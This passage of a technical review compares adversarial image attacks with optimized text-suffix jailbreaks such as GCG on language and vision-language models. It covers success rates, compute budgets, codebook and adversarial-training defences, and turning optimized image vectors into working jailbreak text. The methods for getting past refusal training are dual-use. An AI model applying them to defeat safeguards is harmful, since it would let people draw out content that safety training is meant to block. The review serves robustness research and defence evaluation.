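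Some newer designs don't have the same obstacle. The Janus models use separate image encoders for understanding pictures and for generating them, according to *UniSAFE* (2026), another safety benchmark. An attacker who supplies a picture to such a model needs a gradient through the encoder for understanding, not the one for generation. The label "fusion model" is therefore too broad to predict how hard an image attack will be, which depends on whether the input picture passes through a codebook.

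Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok-MLLM, a later model that converts pictures into discrete tokens. Its developers started from the pretrained language model Llama 2-7B, so it isn't strictly a fusion model. To get a gradient, the attackers used a straight-through estimator. The picture goes through the real codebook in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the attackers treat the codebook as if it had left the vector unchanged, which sets the middle term of the chain rule to 1.

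The loss is therefore correct even though the gradient is not. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker would see the loss stay at 0.16 however far z moved below 0.5, and so would not mistake z = 0.4 for a solution. This avoids the main weakness of the Chameleon results, because an image that succeeds during the search has already passed through the real tokenizer.

The attack cut UniTok-MLLM's average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures from 66.9% to 10.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 brightness levels, and to 6.4% when it could change by up to 4. In selected examples with the 4-level limit and 2,000 steps, the attacker made the model describe an ordinary photograph with a chosen sentence, such as a false warning of a market crash.

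Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or compare their images with GCG, and making a model give wrong answers is easier than making it answer a request it would refuse. Making the model output chosen sentences is closer to a jailbreak, since that attack used the same kind of loss as one that optimizes for a target prefix. But the limits on distortion made the task harder than it would be for a malicious user, who can change the pixels as much as they like. The experiment shows that a codebook doesn't by itself protect a language model from precise control through an image, but it doesn't show how often that control would overcome refusals.

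They also measured how many tokens change when an attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value, altering each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. For two smaller tokenizers that turn a picture into 128 tokens, an average of 125 or 126 tokens changed, even when the attack failed to mislead the model that used them. Crossing the boundaries between codebook entries was therefore easy, but it is hard to find crossings that serve the attacker, as in a suffix search.

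### Adding a codebook as a defence

If a codebook blocks gradients, developers might add one to an adapter model as a defense. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5 in *Q-MLLM*. Their model replaces the features of each image patch with the nearest of 16,000 codebook vectors. They tested it against adversarial images from an older attack called ImgJP and against the corpus image by Qi and colleagues.

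Without a limit on the pixels, LLaVA-1.5 resisted 26.2% of ImgJP attacks and 50.0% of corpus-image attacks. With the codebook, the rates rose to 100% and 97.5%. The only failure was on a request that the new model also answered without an adversarial image, so it is not evidence against the codebook.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the codebook's effect on the gradient, citing curves of the attacker's loss. The loss fell steadily on LLaVA-1.5, but on their model it fell for about 250 steps and then levelled off. With half the step size, it barely moved. They say this is because such small changes almost never reach the next codebook entry.

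The loss curves suggest that some approximate gradient reached the pixels. If none had, PGD would not have changed the image and the loss would have been flat from the first step. Small steps shouldn't leave the attack stuck either, since 2,000 steps of half a brightness level in the same direction could take a pixel across its entire range. More likely, the approximate gradient was too inaccurate to keep the steps going in a useful direction.

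The defence would then weaken as the attacker's approximation improved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness against random search, which needs no gradient. They don't mention trained substitutes like the one used on Chameleon in their list of limitations, though these are a more direct threat. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, where defences looked strong because the attack used to test them was too weak.

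Making the tokenizer harder to manipulate may be a better remedy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained UniTok's encoder to give nearly the same output for a picture and for slightly altered copies of it, and left the language model unchanged. With one such encoder, UniTok-MLLM's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 47.1% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels, and from 6.4% to 39.4% under attacks of up to 4 levels. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. However, the training covered changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, and a jailbreak attacker who starts from random noise has no reason to stay within that limit.

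## How far stronger text attacks have closed the gap

GCG succeeds about as often as an adversarial image on adapter models that researchers have tested alongside their backbones, if the attacker makes a new suffix for each request. A single suffix used for many requests still seems to do worse than a single image, and GCG needs far more computation. Most of this evidence comes from backbones with weak safety training, so we can infer little from it about models that refuse more reliably.

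### GCG's first results

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three other text searches, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. PEZ optimizes continuous vectors and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real tokens. Each search ran for 500 steps on 20 tokens, and AutoPrompt and GCG each tested 512 candidates per step.

In one experiment, each of 100 AdvBench requests got its own suffix. In another, the attacker optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones:

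| Model | Search | Own suffix for each request | One suffix, 25 requests used to make it | One suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |
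| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |

A response counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to fulfil the request, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement. *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark of attacks and defences, describes the AdvBench evaluation simply as substring matching. Both standards are lenient, so these rates probably overstate how many answers were useful.

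Even so, the results made it hard to believe that aligned text-only models resist optimized text. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on nearly every request, whereas ARCA had succeeded in only 8% of cases a month earlier. GCG also worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had put much more effort into safety training.

Better search explains only part of the jump on Vicuna, because AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, reached 95%. The task had also changed, from forcing a particular toxic word to making the model start complying with a request. The choice of search method still mattered, since GBDA did badly in both studies, but AutoPrompt with a target prefix was enough to show that Vicuna was vulnerable.

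This also changes how we should read the first comparison of image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, where the text attack by Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt's search and raised compliance by only about 6 points. Here, an AutoPrompt suffix worked on 98% of new requests. The studies used different judges and model sizes, but the text attack on MiniGPT-4 also optimized for derogatory sentences instead of a target prefix and put its tokens before the request, which probably explains part of its weak result.

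GCG's better search made more difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When using one suffix for many requests, GCG had a success rate on new requests 49 percentage points higher than AutoPrompt's. It also made the model reproduce 57% of a set of harmful strings exactly, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

GCG succeeded less often on Llama-2-7B-Chat when each request had its own suffix (56%) than when new requests shared one (84%). If the judge was right, a working suffix existed for at least 84 of the 100 new requests. Assuming the two sets of requests were about equally hard, the separate searches must have missed many working suffixes, as ARCA did in the solvable cases on GPT-2. Optimizing for several requests at once may have kept the search from getting stuck on suffixes that suited only one of them.

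### The same requests and judge for text and images

*HarmBench* uses the same requests and scoring to compare 18 attacks and 33 language models and defences. Of its 400 text requests, 200 resemble AdvBench requests, 100 come with a passage of context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B judges most answers, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on the benchmark's own validation set. It counts a clear attempt to fulfil the request as a success even if the answer contains mistakes. A separate check looks for actual copyrighted passages.

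The benchmark also includes adversarial images for three vision-language models. In one test, the request is plain text and PGD optimizes an image that starts from random pixels. The success rates fit the same 400 text requests, so two of these models can be compared with related language models. LLaVA-1.5 comes from Vicuna-13B, and Qwen-VL-Chat comes from Qwen-7B:

| Attack | Vicuna-13B family | Qwen-7B family |
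|---|---|---|
| None, on the language model | 19.8% | 13.0% |
| GBDA, on the language model | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| AutoPrompt, on the language model | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| GCG, own suffix for each request | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| Image, on the vision-language model | 66.0% | 62.3% |

Whether images appear to have an advantage depends on which text search they are compared with. For the Vicuna family, the image attack beats GBDA by 52 points and AutoPrompt by 24, but trails GCG by one. For the Qwen family, it leads GCG by three points. With about 400 requests, the standard error of either GCG difference is a little over three points, so neither is good evidence that one attack is stronger.

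The gains down the text rows come mainly from better search, since the researchers adapted GBDA and AutoPrompt to optimize a suffix as GCG does, and all the text attacks were tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge. GBDA did worse than sending the request unchanged. ARCA is missing because its published code did not give good results for targets longer than a few tokens.

Both attacks came closer to the maximum than their overall success rates suggest. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, and hardly any attack can succeed on them because small models seldom remember long passages from books or songs. GCG succeeded on only 6% of the copyright requests to Vicuna-13B, but on 262 of the other 300 requests (87%). The image attack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on 264 requests in all. If between 0 and 10 of those were copyright requests, it succeeded on 85% to 88% of the other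 300. When both attacks succeed this often, the test provides little evidence about which would do better on a more difficult model.

GCG also attacked the original language models rather than the vision-language models made from them, and LLaVA's retraining may have weakened its refusals. *HarmBench* doesn't report how often LLaVA-1.5 complied with the 400 text requests without an attack, so it's unclear how many of the 264 successes needed an adversarial image.

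Results on another 110 requests, each of which refers to a picture, suggest that this matters. LLaVA-1.5 answered 69.1% of them when given the original picture and 74.5% when given an adversarial one, so the optimization added only six successes. But on Qwen-VL-Chat, it raised the rate from 46.4% to 82.7%.

On the third vision-language model, InstructBLIP, the image attack succeeded on 48.8% of the text requests. GCG's success rate on text-only Vicuna, the backbone of InstructBLIP in other studies, was about 17 or 18 points higher. But *HarmBench* may have used a version with a different backbone. It says only that InstructBLIP was fine-tuned from BLIP-2, and BLIP-2 models have more than one kind of backbone.

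The comparison doesn't match compute either. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, GCG took about 20 minutes to make each suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 400 suffixes would take more than five days on one processor.

### One suffix against one image

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, collected 1,445 harmful requests and tried text and image attacks on 11 models. They mainly studied whether attacks transfer between models, but they also tested each attack on the model used to make it. Vicuna-7B and the version of MiniGPT-4 built on it are more closely matched than the pairs in HarmBench, because MiniGPT-4 keeps Vicuna's weights frozen.

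They tried the corpus image and another image optimized to make the model begin by complying. The second image has much the same objective as GCG. They seem to have used one suffix or one image for all the requests. The images in this table had no limit on distortion:

| Attack | Model | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vicuna-7B | 11.0% | 56.8% |
| GCG, made on Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 29.9% | 99.8% |
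| GCG, made on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | 37.4% | 96.1% |
| None | MiniGPT-4 | 9.7% | 87.1% |
| Corpus image | MiniGPT-4 | 36.0% | 92.2% |
| Image optimized for compliance | MiniGPT-4 | 52.4% | 100% |

By Llama Guard's scores, the image optimized for compliance beat the two suffixes by 15 and 22 points. Wang and colleagues also found that an image generalized better than a suffix on MiniGPT-4. HarmBench's near-tie came from inputs tailored to each request. These results suggest that GCG has caught up with image attacks when each input targets one request, but not when one input must work for many.

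The objective mattered here too. The image optimized for compliance clearly beat the stronger suffix, but the corpus image only tied with it. Limiting the distortion removed most of the lead. When each pixel had to stay within 32 brightness levels of its original value, the rate for the image optimized for compliance fell to 36.7%.

Which attack scores higher can depend on the judge. With the same 32-level limit, the corpus image scored 34.1% on Llama Guard, 4 points above the suffix made on Vicuna alone, but 74.2% on the refusal-phrase check, about 26 points below that suffix. Neither judge is very reliable. In *HarmBench*'s comparison with human labels, Llama Guard matched the labels on 66.9% of responses and a refusal-phrase check matched them on 69.9%.

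The models may also differ more than their shared backbone suggests. Without an attack, Llama Guard flagged Vicuna-7B and MiniGPT-4 at almost the same rate, but MiniGPT-4's responses lacked refusal phrases much more often. The researchers list both as Vicuna-7B models without matching the exact release. Including an image, even a harmless one, may also account for some of the difference.

Text attacks other than optimized nonsense can also compete with images. AutoDAN starts with a hand-written jailbreak and revises it with a genetic algorithm, guided by the target model's probability of complying. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded on 57.1% of requests to Vicuna-7B, as scored by Llama Guard, slightly more than the best image did on MiniGPT-4. The best of 27 fixed jailbreaks reached 64.8% with no optimization. Choosing it after seeing the results inflates that figure, but Vicuna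 is plainly easy to attack with text.

### Models that still resist GCG

Llama 2 Chat would make a better test of images against text, because GCG still often fails on it. Reported success rates for one suffix on the 7-billion-parameter version vary enormously:

| Study | Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 new AdvBench requests | Reasonable attempt, with some human judgement | 84% |
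| *HarmBench* | 200 standard requests | Fine-tuned language model | 20.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,445 requests | No refusal phrase | 34.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,445 requests | Llama Guard | 0.6% |

A stricter judge explains part of the drop, since the last two rows score the same responses and differ by 33 points. It can't explain all of it, because even the lenient refusal-phrase check gave a rate 50 points below the original. The requests also differed, and some searches may have found better suffixes than others. Each suffix comes from one run of a partly random search, so testing a single suffix on 1,445 requests reveals little about how well a suffix from another run would work.

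Unlike the first GCG results, HarmBench found that a suffix made for each request did better than a shared one (34.5% versus 20.0% on the standard requests). The original 84% may therefore have depended on an unusually good shared suffix. This weakens the case that separate searches often miss solutions on Llama 2, although one good suffix is enough to prove that solutions exist.

Larger versions of Llama 2 Chat were no harder to attack. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of all HarmBench requests at 7 billion parameters, 30.0% at 13 billion and 37.5% at 70 billion. On requests that included a passage of context, the rates were 58% to 68%. Llama 2 Chat is therefore much more resistant than Vicuna to short, plainly harmful requests, but still fairly vulnerable in other settings.

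Neither HarmBench nor Chen and colleagues used images to attack a vision-language model built on Llama 2 Chat. Pi and colleagues did, but they tailored only the suffix to each request, not the image they compared it with. The most useful comparison would be between an image and a suffix that are both tailored to each request, on a model built on Llama 2 Chat.

Newer open models do not all resist GCG better than Llama 2. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG did better on Qwen3-8B than on Llama 2-7B under all three judges. However, Zhu and colleagues found that GCG seldom produced complete and realistic answers on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. These models are still vulnerable to GCG, but the attack is far less reliable than its first results, which suggested near-certain success.

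*HarmBench* also introduces R2D2, which trains a model specifically against GCG. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes. GCG keeps improving those suffixes against the current model, while R2D2 trains the model to make the target prefix less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Reusing the pool avoids starting a new 20-minute search each time.

GCG succeeded on 5.5% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. With no suffix, the resulting model complied with 14.2% of the same requests. The suffix therefore made the model less likely to comply, perhaps because it had learned to refuse requests followed by strange strings.

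Ordinary-looking text was much more effective against the R2D2 model. TAP, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 60.8% of requests. Working text inputs therefore existed for at least that share, but GCG found them for less than a tenth as many requests. These results provide harmful requests with text inputs known to work on a safety-trained model, which Carlini and colleagues could not get by brute force.

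TAP's result on R2D2 still doesn't show how many working suffixes GCG missed, because TAP can rewrite the whole request, whereas GCG can only add a short string to it. R2D2's training may have removed nearly all the working suffixes but not the working paraphrases. The model takes no images, so nobody can check whether PGD would have found a way around the same training. On Chameleon with the Circuit Breakers defence, adversarial images and GCG suffixes both mostly failed.

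### Better objectives

Researchers have changed many parts of GCG since 2023. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes changes to the target text, the starting suffix and the position of the adversarial tokens, as well as generators trained on successful GCG suffixes. Some methods change several parts at once, such as I-GCG, which uses different target templates and a different starting point and can change several tokens in a step. A higher success rate for such a method doesn't necessarily mean that it searches better.

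A better way of choosing tokens helps only the text attacker, but an image attacker can usually adopt a better objective too. Kim and colleagues roughly tripled the success rate of an image attack on LLaVA-1.5 by changing its objective. If a new objective raises a text attack's success rate from 50% to 80%, comparing that attack with an image attack that still uses the old objective would make the gap look smaller than it is.

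Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, report some of the highest success rates for text. They changed the objective so that the attacker no longer needs one exact opening. If y₁, y₂ and so on are different answers that all comply with request q, the attacker looks for the added text x that maximizes

Σᵢ P(yᵢ | q, x)

If three compliant openings each have a probability of 0.2, the model will use one of them 60% of the time, but a loss based on only the first opening is still 1.61, and GCG would keep changing the suffix to lower it. A loss based on the sum of the probabilities counts all three openings. This should help most when a model is likely to comply but in different wording from the target prefix.

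One stronger text attack succeeded on an average of 89.41% of requests across 18 language models, and on every request for 11 of them. The other seven must have averaged about 73%. These models are clearly not safe from text attacks, but an image attack could still do better on some of them.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the objective, because the search and the allowed text also differ from GCG's, and the average doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Lian and colleagues replaced GCG's token swaps with a tree search that builds a readable prompt a piece at a time and drops candidates with high perplexity. In practice, they optimize the probability of a representative answer rather than the total probability of all compliant answers, while keeping the whole text coherent. They argue that similar answers then become likely as well.

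### Better search at equal compute

Comparing searches by number of steps can be misleading, because one step may test one candidate or several hundred. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead limit each search to a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a model performs.

*TROPT* (2026) allows 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per search, roughly the compute used by one original GCG run on the models it tests. It uses 15 harmful requests and runs each search three times per request. HotFlip did much worse than every other method. GBDA, PEZ and two methods based on beam search, which builds several candidate strings in parallel, also did worse than the best methods, although some of the searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute allowed.

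The two leading methods, MAC and PAL, are variants of GCG. MAC carries some of the gradient from earlier steps into the next one, and PAL slightly changes how GCG samples candidates. The success of such small changes suggests that text search has improved gradually since 2023, with no jump like the one from GBDA to GCG. But 15 requests are too few to settle close rankings, and *TROPT* treats the result partly as a sign that token searches are sensitive to their settings.

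*Claudini* (2026) isolates search more completely by testing how well each method can make a model output random tokens within a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Tricks designed for jailbreaks have no special advantage on this task. For instance, one GCG variant first concentrates on the opening token of a compliant answer, and another gives that token five times the weight of the others. Both rely on a compliant opening leading to a harmful answer, and random text has no such link between its opening and the rest. However, the test doesn't directly measure how well a method overcomes refusals.

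The same way of counting shows what an image attacker could do with GCG's budget. For a model with N parameters and T tokens of input and output, *Claudini* estimates

forward pass: 2NT FLOPs

backward pass: 4NT FLOPs

A GCG step with 512 candidates therefore takes 6NT + 512 · 2NT, or 1,030NT, FLOPs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 500 steps on 83 tokens take almost exactly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which matches TROPT's allowance. An image step takes only 6NT. If an image filling 32 positions replaces the 20-token suffix, the same compute allows about 75,000 image steps, not counting the compute used by the image encoder.

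Carlini and colleagues used at most 500 steps per image, and Qi and colleagues used 5,000. By this count, a full GCG run takes about 150 times as much computation as a 500-step image attack and 15 times as much as a 5,000-step one. Reusing the model's calculations for unchanged tokens would reduce the difference, and GCG can stop early if it finds a working suffix.

Several GCG successors aim mainly to reduce this computation. *Mask-GCG* (2025) lists methods that screen candidates with a smaller model or use momentum to converge faster. Its own method removes suffix tokens that contribute little. Shorter suffixes save some computation, but every candidate still needs its own forward pass. Even a GCG step that tested one candidate instead of 512 would take 8NT, compared with 6NT for an image step with the same number of tokens.

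## Experiments on the vectors that enter the language model

An image attacker can follow a gradient and has vastly more inputs to choose from than a suffix attacker. Either advantage could explain why image attacks need so little computation. Attacks that skip the pixels and change the vectors that the language model receives help separate the two explanations. Their results suggest that the number of possible inputs limits how much exact text an attacker can dictate. A jailbreak needs much less control, and its success seems to depend more on how easy the search is.

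### What a count of inputs can show

For MiniGPT-4, Qi and colleagues got their count of possible images by giving each of the 150,528 pixel values 256 levels, which makes 256^150,528 pictures. Their 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 make 10,000^32 texts. Numbers this large are easier to compare in bits, where b bits distinguish 2^b possibilities:

| Input filling 32 positions | Possible inputs | Bits |
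|---|---|---|
| Image, any pixel values | 10^362,507 | 1,204,224 |
| Image within 16 levels of a photograph | at most 10^228,579 | about 759,000 |
| Tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 10^144 | 479 |
| Words from a dictionary of 10,000 | 10^128 | 425 |

Neither a larger vocabulary nor a tight limit on the distortion changes the comparison much. But the count doesn't show that any of these inputs is harmful. A model that answered everything with the same refusal would accept just as many pictures, and none of them would jailbreak it. The count also includes pictures as separate inputs even if they differ by only one level in one pixel, although the backbone would receive almost the same vectors from them.

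Counting the possible inputs can rule out some kinds of control over a model's output. If an attacker has 10^128 possible texts, a model that always picks the most likely next token can give at most 10^128 different responses to them. To be able to make the model produce every possible long passage word for word, an attacker therefore needs at least as many inputs as there are passages. A jailbreak doesn't require this much control, because any one of the many answers that comply is enough.

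The number of possible inputs also doesn't show how long a search will take. A lock with 30 ten-digit dials has 10^30 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, the lock can be opened in at most 300 tries. A lock with four dials and no clicks has only 10,000 combinations, but opening it may take 10,000 tries. A gradient works a little like the clicks, since the attacker can use it to work out which way to change each number in the input.

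Some experiments on text attacks kept the number of possible inputs fixed and changed only the search. Zou and colleagues ran four searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat, all over the same set of roughly 10^90 suffixes. The success rates on new requests ranged from 0% to 84%, a difference that the size of the space can't explain.

Chameleon provides a rough test of the opposite case, in which the attacker has many more inputs but only an approximate gradient. Its image tokens carry about 42 times as many bits as a 20-token suffix, yet image attacks succeeded less often than GCG when the real tokenizer was in place.

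### Control over the output, bit by bit

The number of inputs matters more when the attacker wants exact control. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measures how much text an attacker can dictate by changing either the vectors or the tokens at the start of the input. It tests eight small text-only models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In the vector attack, the model converts a context of random tokens into embeddings. The attacker adds a perturbation, which can be any list of numbers, to the embeddings at the first a positions, and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the model continue with t random target tokens. An attempt succeeds only if the model, always picking its most likely next token, produces all t targets in order.

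Short targets are easy to force and long ones are not. Fort calls the length at which half the attempts succeed t_max, and finds that it grows in proportion to the number of positions under attack:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ, called the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate per position. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, κ is about 128, so eight positions are enough to dictate roughly 1,000 random tokens.

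He also varied two other quantities. The attacker could change only a fraction f of the numbers in each vector, or had to make one perturbation work for n different contexts, each with its own random target. The formula then becomes

t_max = κ · f · a / n

The results for 12 combinations of these settings on Pythia-1.4B fell close to a single straight line. Changing half the numbers at one position gave about as much control as using one full perturbation for two contexts.

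To compare models, he converts positions and tokens into bits. A vector of d numbers stored at p bits each gives the attacker d · p bits. A token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits to specify, or about 15.6 for these models. The number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit is the attack resistance:

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

Pythia-70M has 512 numbers per vector at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits per position. Each position controls 24.2 tokens, or about 378 bits of output, so χ is about 21.7. (The paper gives 2^2,048 as the number of possible vectors. The correct figure is 2^8,192, but the slip doesn't affect χ.)

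| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Tokens controlled per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

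Fort's description of χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, fits the Pythia models but not the whole table. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, yet the attacker controls three times as many tokens on Pythia-1.4B. The size of the vectors evidently matters, but so does something about how each model was trained.

### The same measurement for tokens

Fort then attacked Pythia-70M by changing its input tokens, without using gradients. Starting with the first position, he tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most likely, and moved to the next position without going back. The context was 40 tokens long, and the targets were one, two or four random tokens.

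Forcing one token half the time took 11.7 attack tokens, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. He combines these results into a rate of about 0.12 output tokens per attack token:

| Attack on Pythia-70M | Output tokens per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Tokens | 0.12 | 8.3 |

Per position, the vector attack is about 200 times as powerful as the token attack, but it also controls about 525 times as many bits. When Fort compares the two per bit, the token attack is stronger, though only by a factor of 2.6. He suggests that this makes sense because the model learned from tokens, not from arbitrary vectors. He concludes that limiting the input to tokens is in some sense a powerful defence, since it leaves the attacker so few bits.

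The close match depends partly on how he counts bits. He counts all 16 bits of every number in the vectors, although he thinks the model probably doesn't use them all. If only about six of the 16 affected the output, χ would be the same for both attacks. If fewer did, the vector attack would be more efficient per bit than the token attack. The value for tokens could also change, because a search that revised its earlier choices might force the same targets with fewer tokens. The factor of 2.6 is therefore less informative than the finding that most of the 200-fold gap disappears when the comparison accounts for input size.

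This result supports the explanation based on the number of possible inputs, at least for exact control. The token attack tried every token at each position, so it avoided the inaccurate gradient estimates that limit GCG's shortlists, but it still controlled very little text. For long random targets, a better search could not have made the token attack match the vector attack, because when the target has more tokens than the attack, there are more possible targets than possible attacks.

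The two searches also differ in how much computation they need. Trying all 50,304 tokens at each of 12 positions takes about 600,000 runs of the model, and it forces one random token about half the time. The vector attack used 300 gradient steps and could force about 24 tokens. An image attacker therefore has a faster search and can force more tokens, and exact dictation uses both advantages.

### How much control a jailbreak needs

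At Fort's rate, a 20-token suffix could force only 2.4 random tokens, fewer than a typical target prefix contains. Yet GCG often makes a model write the whole prefix, because a compliant opening is ordinary language rather than random tokens, and each word makes the next one likely.

By a rough calculation, a 20-token suffix in Fort's models carries about 312 bits, which gives about 38 bits of control at 8.3 input bits per output bit. Forcing an opening that the model would otherwise write with a probability of one in a million takes only about 20 bits, however many tokens the opening contains. In principle, 38 bits would be enough to force an opening with a probability of one in 200 billion.

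This estimate extrapolates far from a measurement on one tiny model with random targets, and safety training could change the rate as well as the probability. But if the true figure is close to it, short suffixes have enough combinations to jailbreak a model like Vicuna, and the difficulty is finding one that works. GCG's success on Vicuna also suggests this. If safety training made compliant openings far less likely, the number of possible suffixes could become the limit.

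The number of bits an attack controls might matter more for universal attacks. If each of 25 requests needed something different from the same suffix, as in the formula with n contexts, the 38 bits would come to about 1.5 bits per request. Real suffixes do better than that, presumably because most requests need the same push towards complying. But an image has far more capacity for whatever differs between requests. In Pythia-70M, freely chosen vectors at 32 positions would control about 774 random tokens, or roughly 12,000 bits.

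The extra room could explain why the image succeeded more often than the suffix on the 66 requests that Wang and colleagues used to make both attacks. It less easily explains why the image's success rate also fell less on new requests. An attack with more room could fit the 66 requests one by one without learning anything general, and its success rate should then fall more. Perhaps gradient descent tends to find simple, widely useful changes to an image before specialized ones, but nobody can tell that from these success rates.

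Fort also measured how an attack's control weakens with distance, which matters for images because most adapter models place the image before the request, with text in between. He put random tokens between the attacked vectors and the target in Pythia-70M and saw no visible loss of control for up to 100 tokens. Control then fell slowly, but with 2,000 tokens in between, a single attacked position could still dictate about eight tokens.

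Text attacks seem to be more sensitive to position. ARCA did far better on LLaMA when its tokens came after the user's question. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect, so they show only that distance need not be a problem for vectors. Qi and colleagues placed the adversarial text where the image would have gone. If the same difference in sensitivity holds in larger models, that position may have weakened the text attack more than the image attack.

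### Removing the vision encoder

Fort's models had no vision encoder and had not learned to process images, but gradient descent on the vectors entering them still gave the attacker precise control. An image attack therefore needs only a way to deliver continuous vectors to a language model to gain this kind of control, even if the encoder has no weakness and visual training has done no damage.

A comparison between vectors and images on the same frozen backbone would have a definite order. Let φ(x) be the vectors that the encoder and projection produce from an image x, and let e be any set of vectors for the same positions. Then

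min L(e) ≤ min L(φ(x))

because every φ(x) is also a possible e. The same is true of token embeddings. If the best possible attack on the vectors failed, no image or text in those positions could succeed. If it succeeded, there might still be no image or text with the same effect.

Pictures can produce only a small fraction of the possible vectors. Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 numbers each, so 32 of them at 16 bits per number hold about 2.6 million bits, more than twice as many as the pixels hold. Fort also put no limit on the size of his perturbations, and lists such limits as a question for later work. His values of κ are better read as measurements of what unrestricted vectors can do than as predictions for images.

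An attacker can upload an adversarial image to any system that accepts images, but can feed in raw vectors only by running the model themselves. To attack a copy that someone else runs, they would have to convert the vectors back into an image or text.

### From image vectors back to text

The last step, converting vectors to text, is relevant to Carlini and colleagues' conjecture that better text attacks would work on aligned models. If an attacker can turn the result of a search over images into a working suffix, then text can reproduce at least some of the image's effect.

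Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported an early version of this idea in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They mainly introduced the ImgJP image attack, which Zhao and colleagues later used to test Q-MLLM, but they also used the image search to attack text-only models and claimed greater efficiency than earlier methods. A separate study by some of the same researchers first appeared in 2024 and was revised as Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak*.

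Ji and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and InternLM2.5-7B, a more recent Chinese model. For each, they ran the image search on a vision-language model built on that language model, then mapped the resulting vectors to text. They sorted the AdvBench requests into nine classes, such as financial crime and hate, and made suffixes from 15 requests in each class. They then tested each class's suffixes on the remaining requests in that class and on requests from the other eight.

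The comparison includes GCG and a method that optimizes vectors directly in the language model, with no image module, before converting them to text:

| Target and method | Hours per class | New requests, same class | Requests from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GCG | 11.2 | 74.7% | 80.1% |
| Llama 2, direct vectors | 0.32 | 33.2% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2, vectors from images | 0.37 | 84.7% | 78.6% |
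| InternLM2.5, GCG | 6.5 | 49.7% | 42.4% |
| InternLM2.5, direct vectors | 0.40 | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| InternLM2.5, vectors from images | 0.42 | 84.6% | 79.7% |

On Llama 2, producing jailbreak text by first optimizing an image was 30 times as fast as GCG. Directly optimizing the vectors that enter the language model was just as fast, so the speed comes from searching a continuous space, not from the image module. The module does make the resulting text work more often.

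Ji and colleagues explain this by how close the vectors are to those of real text. Free optimization can move a vector far from every token's embedding, and the conversion then changes it a great deal. The image module, they argue, keeps the vectors closer to those of ordinary text. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after conversion, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.17 for direct optimization and 0.63 for the image route. (The 2024 version included a cosine similarity of 5.02, which is impossible because the measure can't exceed 1.)

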